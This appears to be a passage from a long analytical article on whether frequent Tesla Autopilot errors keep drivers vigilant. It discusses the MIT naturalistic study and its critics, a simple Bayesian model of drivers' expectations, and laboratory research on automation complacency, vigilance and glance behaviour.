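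The lack of peer review affects how much weight the study deserves, though it isn't evidence of any particular error. Reviewers could have asked how often the annotators disagreed at first, how the situations were spread across drivers, and what the "other" category of responses contained. Good answers would have strengthened the result. The wider research programme did use the normal academic channels. The paper describing its design appeared in the journal *IEEE Access* in 2019, and *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) appeared at an academic conference on automotive interfaces. Two of the 2020 paper's authors, Bruce Mehler and Bryan Reimer, had also worked on the 2019 study.

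The remaining criticisms are about motive. Niedermeyer argues that Fridman was fond of Tesla and had set out to show that automation "can be safe and enjoyable", a phrase Fridman used to describe part of the project's purpose. After the paper came out, Fridman interviewed Musk at Tesla's offices for his podcast, and the podcast's audience grew considerably.

None of this changes what the recordings contain, but it is a reason to look harder at choices that a researcher's hopes could influence, such as what counts as a tricky situation or when a hazard begins. The interview came after the study, so it shows that Fridman benefited from the attention but not that he had planned to. He also had co-authors, and at least one of them, Reimer, was not an uncritical supporter of the industry. In 2018, Reimer told della Cava that interviews with other groups of participants had revealed a "glaring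 gap" in how well people understood automation, and he called for better driver education.

The project's funding came from a consortium set up for competing companies to share driving data, and full members had a right to use the data internally. The researchers said that the members didn't necessarily endorse their conclusions. It isn't obvious which result the group would have preferred, since Tesla's rivals had little to gain from good news about Autopilot. The arrangement matters more for checking the work, because outside critics had no right to the recordings comparable to the members'.

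Niedermeyer has a stake in the argument too. Fridman had blocked him on Twitter after he criticized an earlier project, and Niedermeyer admits that this and other signs of bias affected his view of the research. He gave Fridman no space to respond in his article, though he offered to publish a reply. His suspicions about motive therefore deserve somewhat less weight, but his points about recruitment can be checked against the project's own description of its methods.

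Niedermeyer also criticizes the MIT team for not testing what federal investigators had concluded about the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a truck while Autopilot was on. The investigators faulted Autopilot's design for having no firm limits on where drivers could use it and for not monitoring the driver well enough. Testing those conclusions would have been valuable, but studying a different question doesn't make the team's result wrong.

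Later in 2019 Fridman left the AgeLab, the MIT group that ran the project, for an unpaid position in the aeronautics department. The paper eventually disappeared from MIT's website. Taking a paper off a website is different from a retraction, in which a journal withdraws the paper and normally explains why. A laboratory may take down a page because it has lost confidence in the work or because the person responsible has left. Either way, the removal makes it harder for readers to check the paper's definitions and stated limits against what other people have said about it.

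## How frequent errors could keep a driver attentive

The MIT team proposed two possible reasons why its drivers stayed vigilant. In Rei's summary, drivers learn the system's limits by using it, and tricky situations are common enough to keep them from trusting it too much. Rei concluded from this that drivers may get worse as the system improves. The *imperfection hypothesis* is the claim that frequent errors, and the interventions they require, keep drivers attentive.

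The MIT team didn't test either explanation. The abstract of *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* mentions them only as "possible contributing factors" that the paper discusses. A test would have needed drivers who encountered errors at different rates. The result would also make sense if the volunteers were careful people who would have watched a flawless system just as closely.

Press accounts describe the two factors a little differently. According to Business Insider's *An MIT study found that Tesla Autopilot users were better than expected*, the drivers knew that Autopilot was imperfect and used it in situations it wasn't designed for, and both made them more attentive. These accounts are compatible, because someone who tries Autopilot on a winding back road soon discovers that it can't manage tight bends and also meets more tricky situations.

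Niedermeyer objected in The Drive that the MIT paper treated Autopilot's lack of firm limits as a source of vigilance, when federal investigators had faulted that same lack after Joshua Brown's death. The paper and the investigators could both be right, because experimenting with the system may teach most drivers where it fails while exposing all of them, and everyone nearby, to the failures.

The two factors would affect attention differently if Autopilot improved. A driver who knows that Autopilot struggles on hill crests can relax elsewhere and still be ready at the next crest, and could keep that knowledge even if errors became less frequent. But if drivers are attentive because something goes wrong every few miles, their attention should fade everywhere as errors become rarer.

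### From one error to the next

The hypothesis relies on a chain of five steps:

1. Autopilot makes an error, such as drifting towards the barrier in a bend.
2. The driver notices it.
3. The driver lowers their estimate of how reliable Autopilot is.
4. The driver watches the road more closely.
5. Because of this, the driver catches the next error in time.

Interviews offer some support for the early steps. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, found that drivers described unexpected manoeuvres as wake-up calls that left them more alert. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 drivers, 12 of whom had Teslas, and found that the drivers had formed theories about what their cars could and couldn't perceive. One said that his Tesla would try to stop at the crest of a hill because it couldn't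 see the road beyond. Another avoided the system near crowded boardwalks. But these interviews show only that drivers believe errors made them more careful, not whether they caught later errors.

The driver may not notice the error. If Autopilot fails to register a stopped car in the next lane, the error may have no effect on the drive, and the driver doesn't learn of it. A driver who is looking at a phone will also miss small errors that the car corrects by itself. A driver who watches less can therefore see fewer errors, conclude that the system is better than it is, and watch even less.

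Drivers may notice Autopilot's errors without trusting it less. In a University of Waterloo thesis, Dikmen surveyed Tesla drivers and found that failures were common, but that the drivers were comfortable dealing with them and trusted the system highly. A driver who has easily corrected 50 small drifts may conclude that Autopilot's errors are harmless.

**Drivers may learn nothing about unfamiliar errors from familiar ones.** One of Perry and Ammari's drivers said his car had swerved around a deer but driven straight through large boxes and potholes. Another thought his car would avoid only objects that looked like a cone. Such theories help with hazards the driver has met before, but a driver who has only seen the car avoid a deer might reasonably expect it to avoid a box too. Someone who has learned to watch for faded lane markings may have no reason to expect trouble with a stopped fire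 truck on a well-marked highway.

Drivers may also apply what they learn only to the kind of road where they learned it. The Truth About Cars' *No Fixed Abode* (2016) reported that a Tesla needed 29 interventions on *Car and Driver*'s 50-mile test loop. The column also claimed that plenty of owners completely diverted their attention on easier roads. Its example was a video of a driver listening to an audiobook and looking the wrong way when the car swerved to avoid a side collision and prompted him to take over. One video can't show how common this was, but it shows that a system can err often on difficult roads and still leave a driver inattentive on an easy one.

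**The driver may stop using the system.** Annoyance at frequent errors can lead to disuse, where a driver gives up a system that would have helped. A driver who uses Autopilot only on easy roads will see fewer errors, and so may come to trust it more. If the wariest owners stop using it entirely, the remaining users will be more trusting on average. News can also affect use. The Drive's *Tesla Sees Autopilot Usage Decrease After High Profile Crashes* reported a fall in use in its headline, but quoted Musk as saying that use was climbing.

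**Drivers with a low opinion of Autopilot may not watch it more closely, and closer watching may not be enough.** People buy a car that steers itself partly to avoid the work of steering. In Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins said that "no one is going to buy a partially-automated car" just to monitor the automation. Some errors also leave even a watchful driver too little time to react.

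A rival explanation doesn't involve trust. The Yerkes-Dodson law holds that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal and worse when they are under-stimulated or over-stimulated. Biondi (2018) describes how researchers have used it to explain drivers' boredom and passive fatigue. On this account, an intervention helps because it gives a bored driver something to do. The driver could become more alert without changing their opinion of Autopilot, and a conversation or a demanding stretch of road might help just as much.

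### How expectations fall during error-free miles

A simple rule shows how a driver's expectations might respond to experience:

expected errors per mile = (*a* + errors seen) / (*b* + miles driven)

The numbers *a* and *b* describe the driver's initial belief, as if the driver had already seen *a* errors in *b* miles. If *b* is large, it takes many miles to change that belief. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem if errors arrive at random at a constant rate and the driver's initial uncertainty about that rate follows a gamma distribution. Drivers don't do this calculation, so the rule is an illustration and not a finding about them.

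Suppose a new owner starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, and so expects an error every 10 miles. After 90 miles without an error, the expected rate falls to 1/100, or one every 100 miles. After 990 miles without one, it falls to one every 1,000 miles. If the owner had instead seen 99 errors in those 990 miles, the expected rate would be 100/1,000, still one every 10 miles. Under the imperfection hypothesis, an owner who sees frequent errors has a reason to keep watching, while an owner who sees none gradually loses that reason.

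A single error after a long quiet period doesn't restore a driver's original caution. If the first owner sees an error at mile 990, the expected rate doubles to one every 500 miles, still 50 times lower than on the first day. Real drivers may react much more strongly to a frightening error than this rule implies, at least for a while.

The rule counts only the errors the driver notices. If Autopilot errs every 10 miles and the driver notices half of the errors, the estimate will settle near one error every 20 miles, however far they drive.

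The rule also gives old miles as much weight as new ones, which works poorly for a product that changes through software updates. Under the rule, a driver who has gone 9,990 miles without an error, then gets an update that causes one every 100 miles, would still expect only about one every 5,000 miles after seeing the first. Mukherjee and colleagues found that drivers relearn a system's limits after updates, so people probably discount old experience more than the rule does, though they don't always discard it. The MIT participant who commented on Slashdot still watched for highway exits, even though he said Autopilot no longer followed the wrong line into them.

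After a fatal Model X crash in 2018, Musk told investors that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve complacent, experienced users who "get too used to it", Inverse reported. This is consistent with the rule, since experienced users have usually driven many uneventful miles and so should expect few errors. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports a similar pattern with Volvo's Pilot Assist. Drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the system.

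Musk's remark fits less well with the idea that drivers learn Autopilot's limits by using it, because experienced users should then know those limits best. He partly addressed this by saying that these users understand Autopilot well but overestimate how much they know. This could happen if they know the common errors but not the rare ones.

The remark is weak evidence, though. Musk was denying that Tesla had misled drivers into thinking the car was autonomous, so he had an interest in blaming complacency. Experienced users may also drive most of the miles on Autopilot. If so, most serious crashes would involve them even if they were no more complacent than beginners.

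### When a better system is more dangerous

What matters for safety is how often the system errs and the driver fails to catch it:

unhandled failures = error rate × probability of a miss

Improving Autopilot makes its errors rarer, but it may also make drivers less attentive and so more likely to miss each error. If errors become ten times rarer, for example, the number of missed errors falls only if drivers become less than ten times as likely to miss each one.

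The following numbers are invented to show how this could work:

| System | Errors per 1,000 miles | Share missed | Unhandled failures per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors | 100 | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| Occasional errors | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Very rare errors | 0.01 | 60% | 0.006 |

Of these systems, the one with occasional errors has the most unhandled failures. It makes one-hundredth as many errors as the most error-prone system, but its drivers are 400 times as likely to miss each one, so unhandled failures are four times as common. If errors become another 100 times rarer, the chance of missing each one only triples, so unhandled failures fall by 97%.

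A driver can't miss more than 100% of errors. A system that made fewer than 0.05 errors per 1,000 miles, or one every 20,000 miles, would therefore have fewer unhandled failures than the frequent-error system even if its driver missed every error. At most, the imperfection hypothesis predicts that a middle range of error rates is dangerous, not that every improvement makes driving more dangerous.

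Drivers learn little from their own experience in that middle range. Suppose a driver glances at a phone for five seconds at a time at 60 mph. With 100 errors per 1,000 miles, an error would begin during about one glance in 120, so the driver would soon get a fright. With one error per 1,000 miles, that would happen in about one glance in 12,000. At that rate, someone who drives 4,000 miles a year on the system would meet only about four errors a year, and could get into the habit of looking at the phone long before an error began during a glance.

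This driver may correctly believe that the system errs once every 1,000 miles and still watch too little, because that error rate is far too high at highway speed if nobody catches the mistakes.

The frequent-error case loosely resembles the MIT data, in which drivers met a tricky situation every 9.2 miles, though many of those may not have been Autopilot errors. The invented miss rate of 0.05% is slightly higher than the most favourable reading of the MIT results allows. The 20% and 60% figures have no similar basis in data. If drivers missed 4% of errors instead of 20%, the system with occasional errors would have 0.04 unhandled failures per 1,000 miles and would be slightly safer than the one with frequent errors.

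The calculation also leaves out severity. Most unhandled failures don't cause a crash, and the errors that remain in a better system may be more or less dangerous than the ones its engineers have removed. The calculation doesn't compare any of these systems with driving by hand, either.

Musk has in effect argued that Tesla would soon be past the dangerous range. In *Elon Musk*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked whether a minority of drivers might become less vigilant. Musk replied that the system was improving so fast that the question would soon be moot. He said he would be "shocked" if human intervention weren't making the car less safe by the following year, and compared a supervising driver to an elevator operator whose lever only adds danger. His argument is sound for a system with very rare errors. But seven years later, Tesla still sells FSD (Supervised) as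 a system the driver must watch. Musk accepted that monitoring the driver makes sense while a system is no more reliable than a person.

### What would support or refute the hypothesis

The hypothesis makes several predictions that researchers can check:

- **Fewer errors should mean less attention.** If the same people drive the same roads with two systems, they should look away more, and respond later to errors, with the more reliable one. Experiments that vary reliability on purpose test this most directly. Equal attention would count against the hypothesis.
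- **Attention should rise after an error and then decline.** The number of error-free miles should predict the decline better than time at the wheel does. According to Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot*, people in an early flight simulation detected failures more often in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than in the last 10. That could reflect growing trust, but also plain fatigue.
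- **The cause of an intervention should matter.** Drivers should become more watchful after correcting an error than after taking over to leave the highway. If both have the same effect, the stimulation of taking over is the better explanation.
- **Months of use should affect drivers differently depending on how often their system errs.** Attention should hold up among people who keep meeting errors and decline among people who don't. If it declines equally in both groups, habit is a better explanation than the error rate.
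- **Drivers used to frequent errors should also catch unfamiliar ones.** If they respond well on a hill crest they know but miss a new kind of hazard, they have learned where the system fails without becoming more vigilant in general.

To test whether frequent errors keep drivers attentive, researchers need to control the error rate themselves or find a change in it that drivers didn't choose, such as one caused by a software update. Comparing owners who report many errors with owners who report few isn't enough. Attentive drivers notice more errors, so reported errors and attention would be correlated even if errors had no effect on attention.

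### Why Tesla shouldn't leave errors in or add them

Keeping Autopilot imperfect could be more dangerous even if the hypothesis is true, because each error is a chance for something to go wrong. Suppose engineers added 99 errors per 1,000 miles to the system that makes only one. To keep unhandled failures at the old level, drivers would have to miss no more than 0.2% of errors, down from 20%. If they missed 1%, there would be one unhandled failure per 1,000 miles, five times as many as before. People in other cars would bear some of this risk without having agreed to it.

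A better version of the proposal would use harmless errors, such as a slight drift that the car always corrects in time. Only genuine errors could then lead to a failure, so even a modest gain in attention would help. But drivers might learn that the drifts never matter and stop responding to them, or get annoyed and switch the system off. Drivers would also learn little about stopped vehicles from an artificial drift, and the drift could provoke an abrupt and dangerous correction.

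The car's attention reminders can also prompt a driver to look up, without the car making a mistake. *Finding windows of opportunity* reports that 14 people observed during their first month with Autopilot came to respond faster to these reminders.

Designers can also show drivers a system's existing limitations. In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Fridman (2019) calls this principle "Imperfect by Design". He argues that engineers should concentrate on communicating limitations rather than removing them, though he doesn't propose adding errors. He describes a prototype car that shows the driver how it perceives the road and how uncertain it is, and writes that this worked better than giving warnings. However, Mukherjee and colleagues cite research in which detailed explanations of a car's actions revealed its errors and made people more anxious without making them feel safer.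 Some anxiety might be useful if it kept drivers watching the road, but a complicated display could also draw their eyes away from it.

When Fridman asked Musk on the podcast about showing drivers this uncertainty, Musk said most people wouldn't understand it. Tesla's screen instead shows a simplified picture of the cars and lane lines that the system has detected, which drivers can compare with the view through the windscreen. A driver could notice that the system has missed a truck before the car reaches it, but only if they were already comparing the two.

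## What experiments show about error rates and monitoring

Laboratory researchers can vary how often an automated system fails and count how many failures people catch, which the MIT team couldn't do. Psychologists began running such experiments with simulated cockpits in the early 1990s. Their results support part of the imperfection hypothesis, but people also missed failures that came more often than the tricky situations in the MIT cars.

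### Steady and changing failure rates in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, compared people using automation of constant reliability with people using automation whose reliability repeatedly rose and fell. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe what appears to be the first experiment in that paper.

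Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on a computer screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold a set level, and supervised automation that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every 10-minute block, a gauge's pointer shifted from its normal position. The automation usually detected the fault and corrected it within four seconds. When it didn't, the person had about 10 seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers told participants that the automation wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch its failures.

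People supervised one of three versions:

- **Constant high reliability:** the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in each block and left two for the person.
- **Constant low reliability:** it caught nine and left seven.
- **Variable reliability:** it alternated between those two levels every 10 minutes.

The experiment lasted two hours, spread over four sessions. In the first 10-minute block, people with constant and variable automation detected failures about equally well. From the second block on, the variable group caught significantly more failures, and after the fourth block it caught over 80%. The constant group's detection rate stayed low. Both groups did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group didn't catch more failures by neglecting those tasks.

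The comparison between the two constant versions is harder to reconcile with the imperfection hypothesis. People whose automation failed seven times per block didn't catch a significantly larger share of the failures than people whose automation failed twice. If people adjusted their watchfulness to the number of errors they saw, the first group should have watched more closely.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the advantage of variable automation from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. Langer argued that people form a view of a device when they first meet it and become surer of it each time the device behaves the same way. On this account, changes in reliability keep that view from becoming fixed. Autopilot's reliability also varies, because it handles straight highways better than winding back roads, so MIT's drivers may have been closer to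 the variable group. But Parasuraman's experiment measured detection and didn't measure people's mindset.

The lack of a difference between two and seven failures is weak evidence that frequency doesn't matter, because each constant version had only six users if the researchers divided people evenly. In a 1993 study that also varied reliability, May and colleagues found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

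For the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the researchers shut the automation off, so each participant had to catch all 16 faults in each block. The constant group improved but never reached the variable group's level. This only partly fits the idea that a burst of errors makes people more watchful, and a fault about every 38 seconds would attract attention in any case.

Competing tasks also mattered. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. An Autopilot driver has no second task to do by hand, unless they pick up a phone or start eating. The poor detection in the cockpit therefore applies more to a driver who is doing something else than to one who is only watching the road.

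More reliable automation can make up for poorer monitoring. With the low-reliability automation, a person who catches 80% of the failures brings the share of faults handled to 56.25% + 0.8 × 43.75%, or 91.25%. With the high-reliability automation, a person would need to catch only 30% of the failures to reach the same total.

### When failures are rare

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied people watching for a single failure in the half-hour flight simulation that Undark described. People were less likely to detect the failure if it occurred late in the session. Psychologists call this decline over time the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth documented it in 1948 by having people watch a clock hand for movements of a particular size.

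People get worse at monitoring over time even when there is no automation to trust, as in Mackworth's clock test. This effect, called the vigilance decrement, makes it hard to interpret experiments in which people monitor a more reliable system less well. They may watch less because they trust the system, or they may miss failures because rare events are hard to keep watching for.

In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring its displays for failures. One tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, people trusted the automation more and monitored it less well. At realistic levels of reliability, their monitoring was severely impaired. People also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system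 and when the display was harder to read.

The imperfection hypothesis predicts this pattern, including the decline with experience. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, apparently covers the same two studies. It also found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, were poorer monitors. But the researchers controlled reliability and only measured trust, so the studies are good evidence that reliability affects monitoring and weaker evidence that trust is the reason.

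People may also be slow to notice when a good system gets worse, as a driver-assistance system could after a software update. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability started at 75% or 90% and then fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, or stayed the same. When the loss was small, people who had started with the 90% aid were less likely to report a failure. The experiment didn't involve driving, but it suggests that people can miss a modest decline in a system that has been reliable.

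People miss some errors even when they are fairly common. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated the joystick task for six people and had the target drift slowly off centre now and then, a little like a car wandering in its lane. Asked afterwards, people reported noticing about half of the drifts. The researchers didn't ask after every block, so that people wouldn't look for drifts, but this means some may have noticed drifts and forgotten them.

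Besides errors, switching a task between the person and the computer can improve monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested two designs that do this as circumstances change. One used a model to decide when to switch, and the other used the person's performance. Both improved people's monitoring of the automation. This supports the rival view that taking over a task can itself restore attention, whatever the reason for taking over.

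Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments on the *degree* of automation, meaning how much of the work of gathering information, deciding and acting is automated, as distinct from how reliably it is done. With a higher degree of automation, people and machines together performed better in routine operation but worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. Autopilot goes further still, since it also carries out the steering and braking it selects. These results suggest that Autopilot impairs drivers' supervision whether it errs often or rarely.

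### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, showed on a test track that attention may not be enough to prevent missed failures, which researchers in the cockpit experiments treated as lapses of attention. Across three experiments, 106 drivers each supervised a highly reliable system for about 30 minutes while following another car. The car in front then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to act to avoid hitting.

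The researchers gave drivers explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%.

Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to a mismatch between what drivers expected and what the car did. A driver can see a stopped car but not realize they need to act, because the system has handled everything else for half an hour and they expect it to brake. By the time they realize it won't, it may be too late.

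An eye-tracking camera would classify these people as attentive, and a torque sensor could register their hands on the wheel, but neither could detect that they were waiting for the car to act. A driver could therefore over-trust the system without looking inattentive.

The test track may have exaggerated the problem. Volunteers might assume that researchers wouldn't let them hit anything dangerous, and running over a garbage bag can be a sensible choice. The drivers also had only half an hour with the system, while MIT's drivers had used Autopilot for months and had learned where it worked poorly. But the researchers chose the hazard, so they could count drivers who did nothing, which the MIT method couldn't do.

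The experiment supports the hypothesis in one respect. If expectations decide whether a driver acts, an error that changes those expectations could be useful. A driver whose car has already failed to brake for a stationary object has a strong reason to brake for the next one. Explicit instructions didn't reliably have that effect, which gives some support to the MIT team's suggestion that drivers learn a system's limits by using it. But every driver on the track had a highly reliable system, so the study can't show whether earlier errors would have prevented the crashes. It's also unclear whether a history of small lane drifts would help, since they would give a driver little reason to doubt the brakes.

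### What drivers take in while the car steers

Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, asked where a driver's spare attention goes. Twenty-seven students and research staff at the University of Windsor wore an eye-tracker and drove a simulated highway twice, once by hand and once with partial automation. Each drive passed 10 billboards with familiar brand logos. The researchers told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, but didn't tell them that a memory test would follow.

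With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look at the billboards and to recognize the logos afterwards. They looked at billboards less towards the end of the automated drive, but their recognition didn't decline. Jalal Eddine and colleagues concluded that automation may shift drivers' attention from supervising the car to things at the edge of the scene.

The first half of that conclusion follows from the results, but the second half is a hypothesis, because the study tested whether drivers remembered billboards, not whether they caught a failure. A driver with enough spare attention to notice a coffee logo may also have enough to notice a deer by the road. Still, the study shows that drivers can look outside the car and be alert enough to remember what they saw, while giving some of their attention to things that don't matter for driving.

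Experiments with hazards offer more direct evidence. Jalal Eddine and colleagues describe a simulator study by Greenlee and colleagues in which drivers had to press a button when they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously in their lane and ignore vehicles that had stopped safely. Drivers' performance held steady over time when they drove by hand, but with partial automation they gave more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from harmless ones. Biondi and colleagues, using a different detection task, also found a steeper decline with partial automation.

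The comparison with manual driving helps rule out boredom with the button task as the only cause of the decline, because boredom alone should have caused a decline in both conditions. But it doesn't show what happens when the automation errs more often, because it only compares automation with no automation.

Results for more capable systems don't carry over easily to Autopilot. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) found that 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car looked at its tablet display for long periods while the car drove. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so behaviour that would be complacent in a Tesla may be acceptable there.

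### Does laboratory vigilance transfer to driving?

Researchers have long disputed whether people on a real road behave like people watching Mackworth's clock. To test this, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, used the most-cited vigilance research to list 18 features of the classic situation, such as being alone, watching for a long time, and looking for rare signals among frequent distractions. They then checked 69 vigilance tasks from 39 publications on driving against this list.

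Tasks that were part of normal driving shared an average of only 36% of the features, while tasks that researchers had added, such as responding to an unrelated light, shared 64%. Cabrall and colleagues concluded that the vigilance decrement has little overlap with the tasks in driving research, and that it remains uncertain what vigilance means on a real road.

The driving tasks may resemble the classic situation more closely than the 36% match suggests, though. The publications didn't specify whether another 46% of the features were present, and only 18% clearly contradicted the classic situation. About two-thirds of the features that could be judged matched, so poor reporting accounts for much of the apparent gap. Only 21% of the driving tasks came with a stated signal rate, and testing the imperfection hypothesis requires that rate.

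The objection is still serious for simulator results. Other traffic was present in 91% of on-road tasks but only 48% of simulator tasks. Simulator studies also required people to hold a fixed speed or lane position about twice as often as on-road studies did. Real drivers can slow down, change lanes or switch the automation off when they feel their attention going, and a mistake can kill them. These differences could make them more vigilant than people in simulators.

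However, supervising Autopilot may resemble the classic task more than ordinary driving does, because Autopilot removes most of the constant work of steering. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching something on which very little happens. A driver using Autopilot alone on an empty highway at night is in roughly that position, though the same driver has plenty to look at in dense traffic.

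Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that the vigilance decrement does occur in real jobs. They cite a review that found that performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. They say watching automation for rare failures may be the task least suited to human attention, and they doubt that motivation can reliably overcome this limit.

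Sharpe and colleagues partly overstate their case. They say that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance, because the reported effects often exceed 0.70 on a measure called partial eta squared. That measure leaves out variation due to other factors in the analysis, such as stable differences between people, so it can be large even when time explains a modest share of the total. They accept that experienced operators can sometimes compensate by using their knowledge of the situation, which is close to the anticipation that the MIT team reported. Sharpe and colleagues list the supervision of partly automated cars as still needing study.

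Research on vigilance also gives some support to the imperfection hypothesis. Cabrall and colleagues cite a 2008 review by Chan that lists more frequent signals as one of the things that reduce the vigilance decrement. Frequent Autopilot errors could therefore help drivers stay attentive even if their trust in the system didn't change.

### How the laboratory error rates compare with Autopilot's

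At 60 mph a car covers a mile a minute, so one failure per minute in a laboratory corresponds to one failure per mile on a highway. The conversion is crude, because a pointer shifting on a gauge is very different from a car drifting towards a barrier, but it is enough to check whether the experiments covered the relevant range of failure rates.

| Setting | What people had to catch | Equivalent spacing at 60 mph |
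|---|---|---|
| Cockpit, low reliability | 7 failures in 10 minutes | One every 1.4 miles |
| Cockpit, high reliability | 2 failures in 10 minutes | One every 5 miles |
| MIT's Tesla drivers | Tricky situations | One every 9 to 13 miles |
| Test track | 1 obstacle after 30 minutes | One in 30 miles |

The MIT rate falls between two rates at which people in other experiments performed badly. Cockpit users with constant automation missed many failures that came every five minutes, and more than a quarter of the test-track drivers hit an obstacle that came after 30 minutes. Many of MIT's tricky situations weren't Autopilot errors, so the drivers probably saw errors less often than the table implies. An error roughly every 10 miles therefore doesn't by itself explain why the MIT team found no late responses. Plausible reasons for the difference are that the drivers knew where Autopilot struggled,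 the roads varied in difficulty, there was no compulsory second task, and the drivers were in danger of a real crash.

The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that reliability affects monitoring. Bailey and Scerbo found that people monitor a more reliable system less well, and May and colleagues found that they catch a larger share of failures when failures are common. There is also good evidence that people monitor better when reliability varies. The evidence that noticing an error lowers trust is weaker, because most of the experiments compared trust across systems and didn't track it from one error to the next. Some drivers watch the road and still fail to catch the error, as the test-track crashes show. None of these experiments followed the same drivers through every step from noticing one error to catching a later one.

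The experiments also leave out the low error rates that matter most for a better Autopilot. To see how people supervise a car that errs once every 1,000 miles, researchers would need more than 16 hours of highway driving per error. Recordings of owners in their own cars can cover those distances, but researchers can't control when the car makes a mistake.

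## Where drivers look and whether they hold the wheel

Alberto Morando, Pnina Gershon, Bruce Mehler and Bryan Reimer wrote three papers on Tesla drivers as part of the MIT programme that produced the 2019 result. They found that drivers looked away from the road more and for longer, and let go of the wheel more often, with Autopilot on than when driving by hand. This seems to contradict the 2019 finding that drivers never responded late. Both results can be true, but probably only if drivers are fairly good at choosing when to look away.

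### Before and after the driver takes over

In a 2020 paper, Morando and colleagues examined the moments when drivers switched Autopilot off on ordinary trips. In a 2021 journal paper, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues used 290 highway disengagements to model where drivers look and for how long. Drivers initiated all of them, and none was in response to danger. The glance data come only from these disengagements, although press reports emphasized the half-million miles in the project's database.

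Drivers looked at the road less before they switched Autopilot off than after. Each comparison is of the same driver on the same stretch of road, so the difference can't come from careless drivers or dull routes. It may come partly from the reason for taking over. A driver who is about to leave the highway has to find and follow the ramp, and would probably watch the road more closely even if Autopilot had never been on.

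The researchers separated glances at mirrors and side windows, which help with driving, from glances down or at the centre of the dashboard, which mostly don't. Drivers who look down are usually looking at their lap or a phone, and the centre of a Tesla's dashboard holds its large touchscreen. With Autopilot on, drivers checked the mirrors and windows less often, and glances down or at the screen became the most frequent and longest kind of off-road glance.

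Ulitskaya reports in *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*, a Cars.com article, that 22% of these downward and centre-screen glances lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, compared with 4% in manual driving. The percentages exclude glances at the mirrors and windows. In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements*, Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) summarize the same research, saying the average glance was 0.3 seconds longer with Autopilot on and the share of glances over two seconds rose by 425%. The 425% figure matches a rise from about 4% to 22%.

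The model has two parts. One gives the probability that a driver's glance will move from one place to another, such as from the road to the screen, and the other gives the length of each glance. A computer can draw from the two in turn to generate an artificial sequence of glances that resembles a real driver's. Engineers could then put this simulated driver in a simulated car, make the traffic ahead brake at different moments, and count how often the driver looks up in time.

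Drivers didn't make up for the longer glances away by looking at the road for longer in between. If a driver alternates between the road and something else, the share of time spent looking away is

*t*<sub>off</sub> / (*t*<sub>on</sub> + *t*<sub>off</sub>),

where *t*<sub>on</sub> and *t*<sub>off</sub> are the average lengths of the two kinds of glance. Suppose, for illustration, that someone watches the road for 3 seconds at a time and looks away for 0.8 seconds, which comes to 21% of the time. If the looks away lengthen to 1.1 seconds, the share rises to 27%. To bring it back to 21%, the driver would have to watch the road for about 4.1 seconds at a time. Morando and colleagues found little difference in the length of on-road glances.

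### Why researchers count glances over two seconds

The two-second threshold comes from research on manual driving. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a literature review, traces it to the 100-Car study, a naturalistic driving study in which single glances of more than two seconds significantly increased the risk of a crash. NHTSA then used that length in its guidelines for electronic devices in cars, which treat a device as inappropriate if a task on it requires the driver to look away for more than 2 seconds at once or more than 12 seconds in total.

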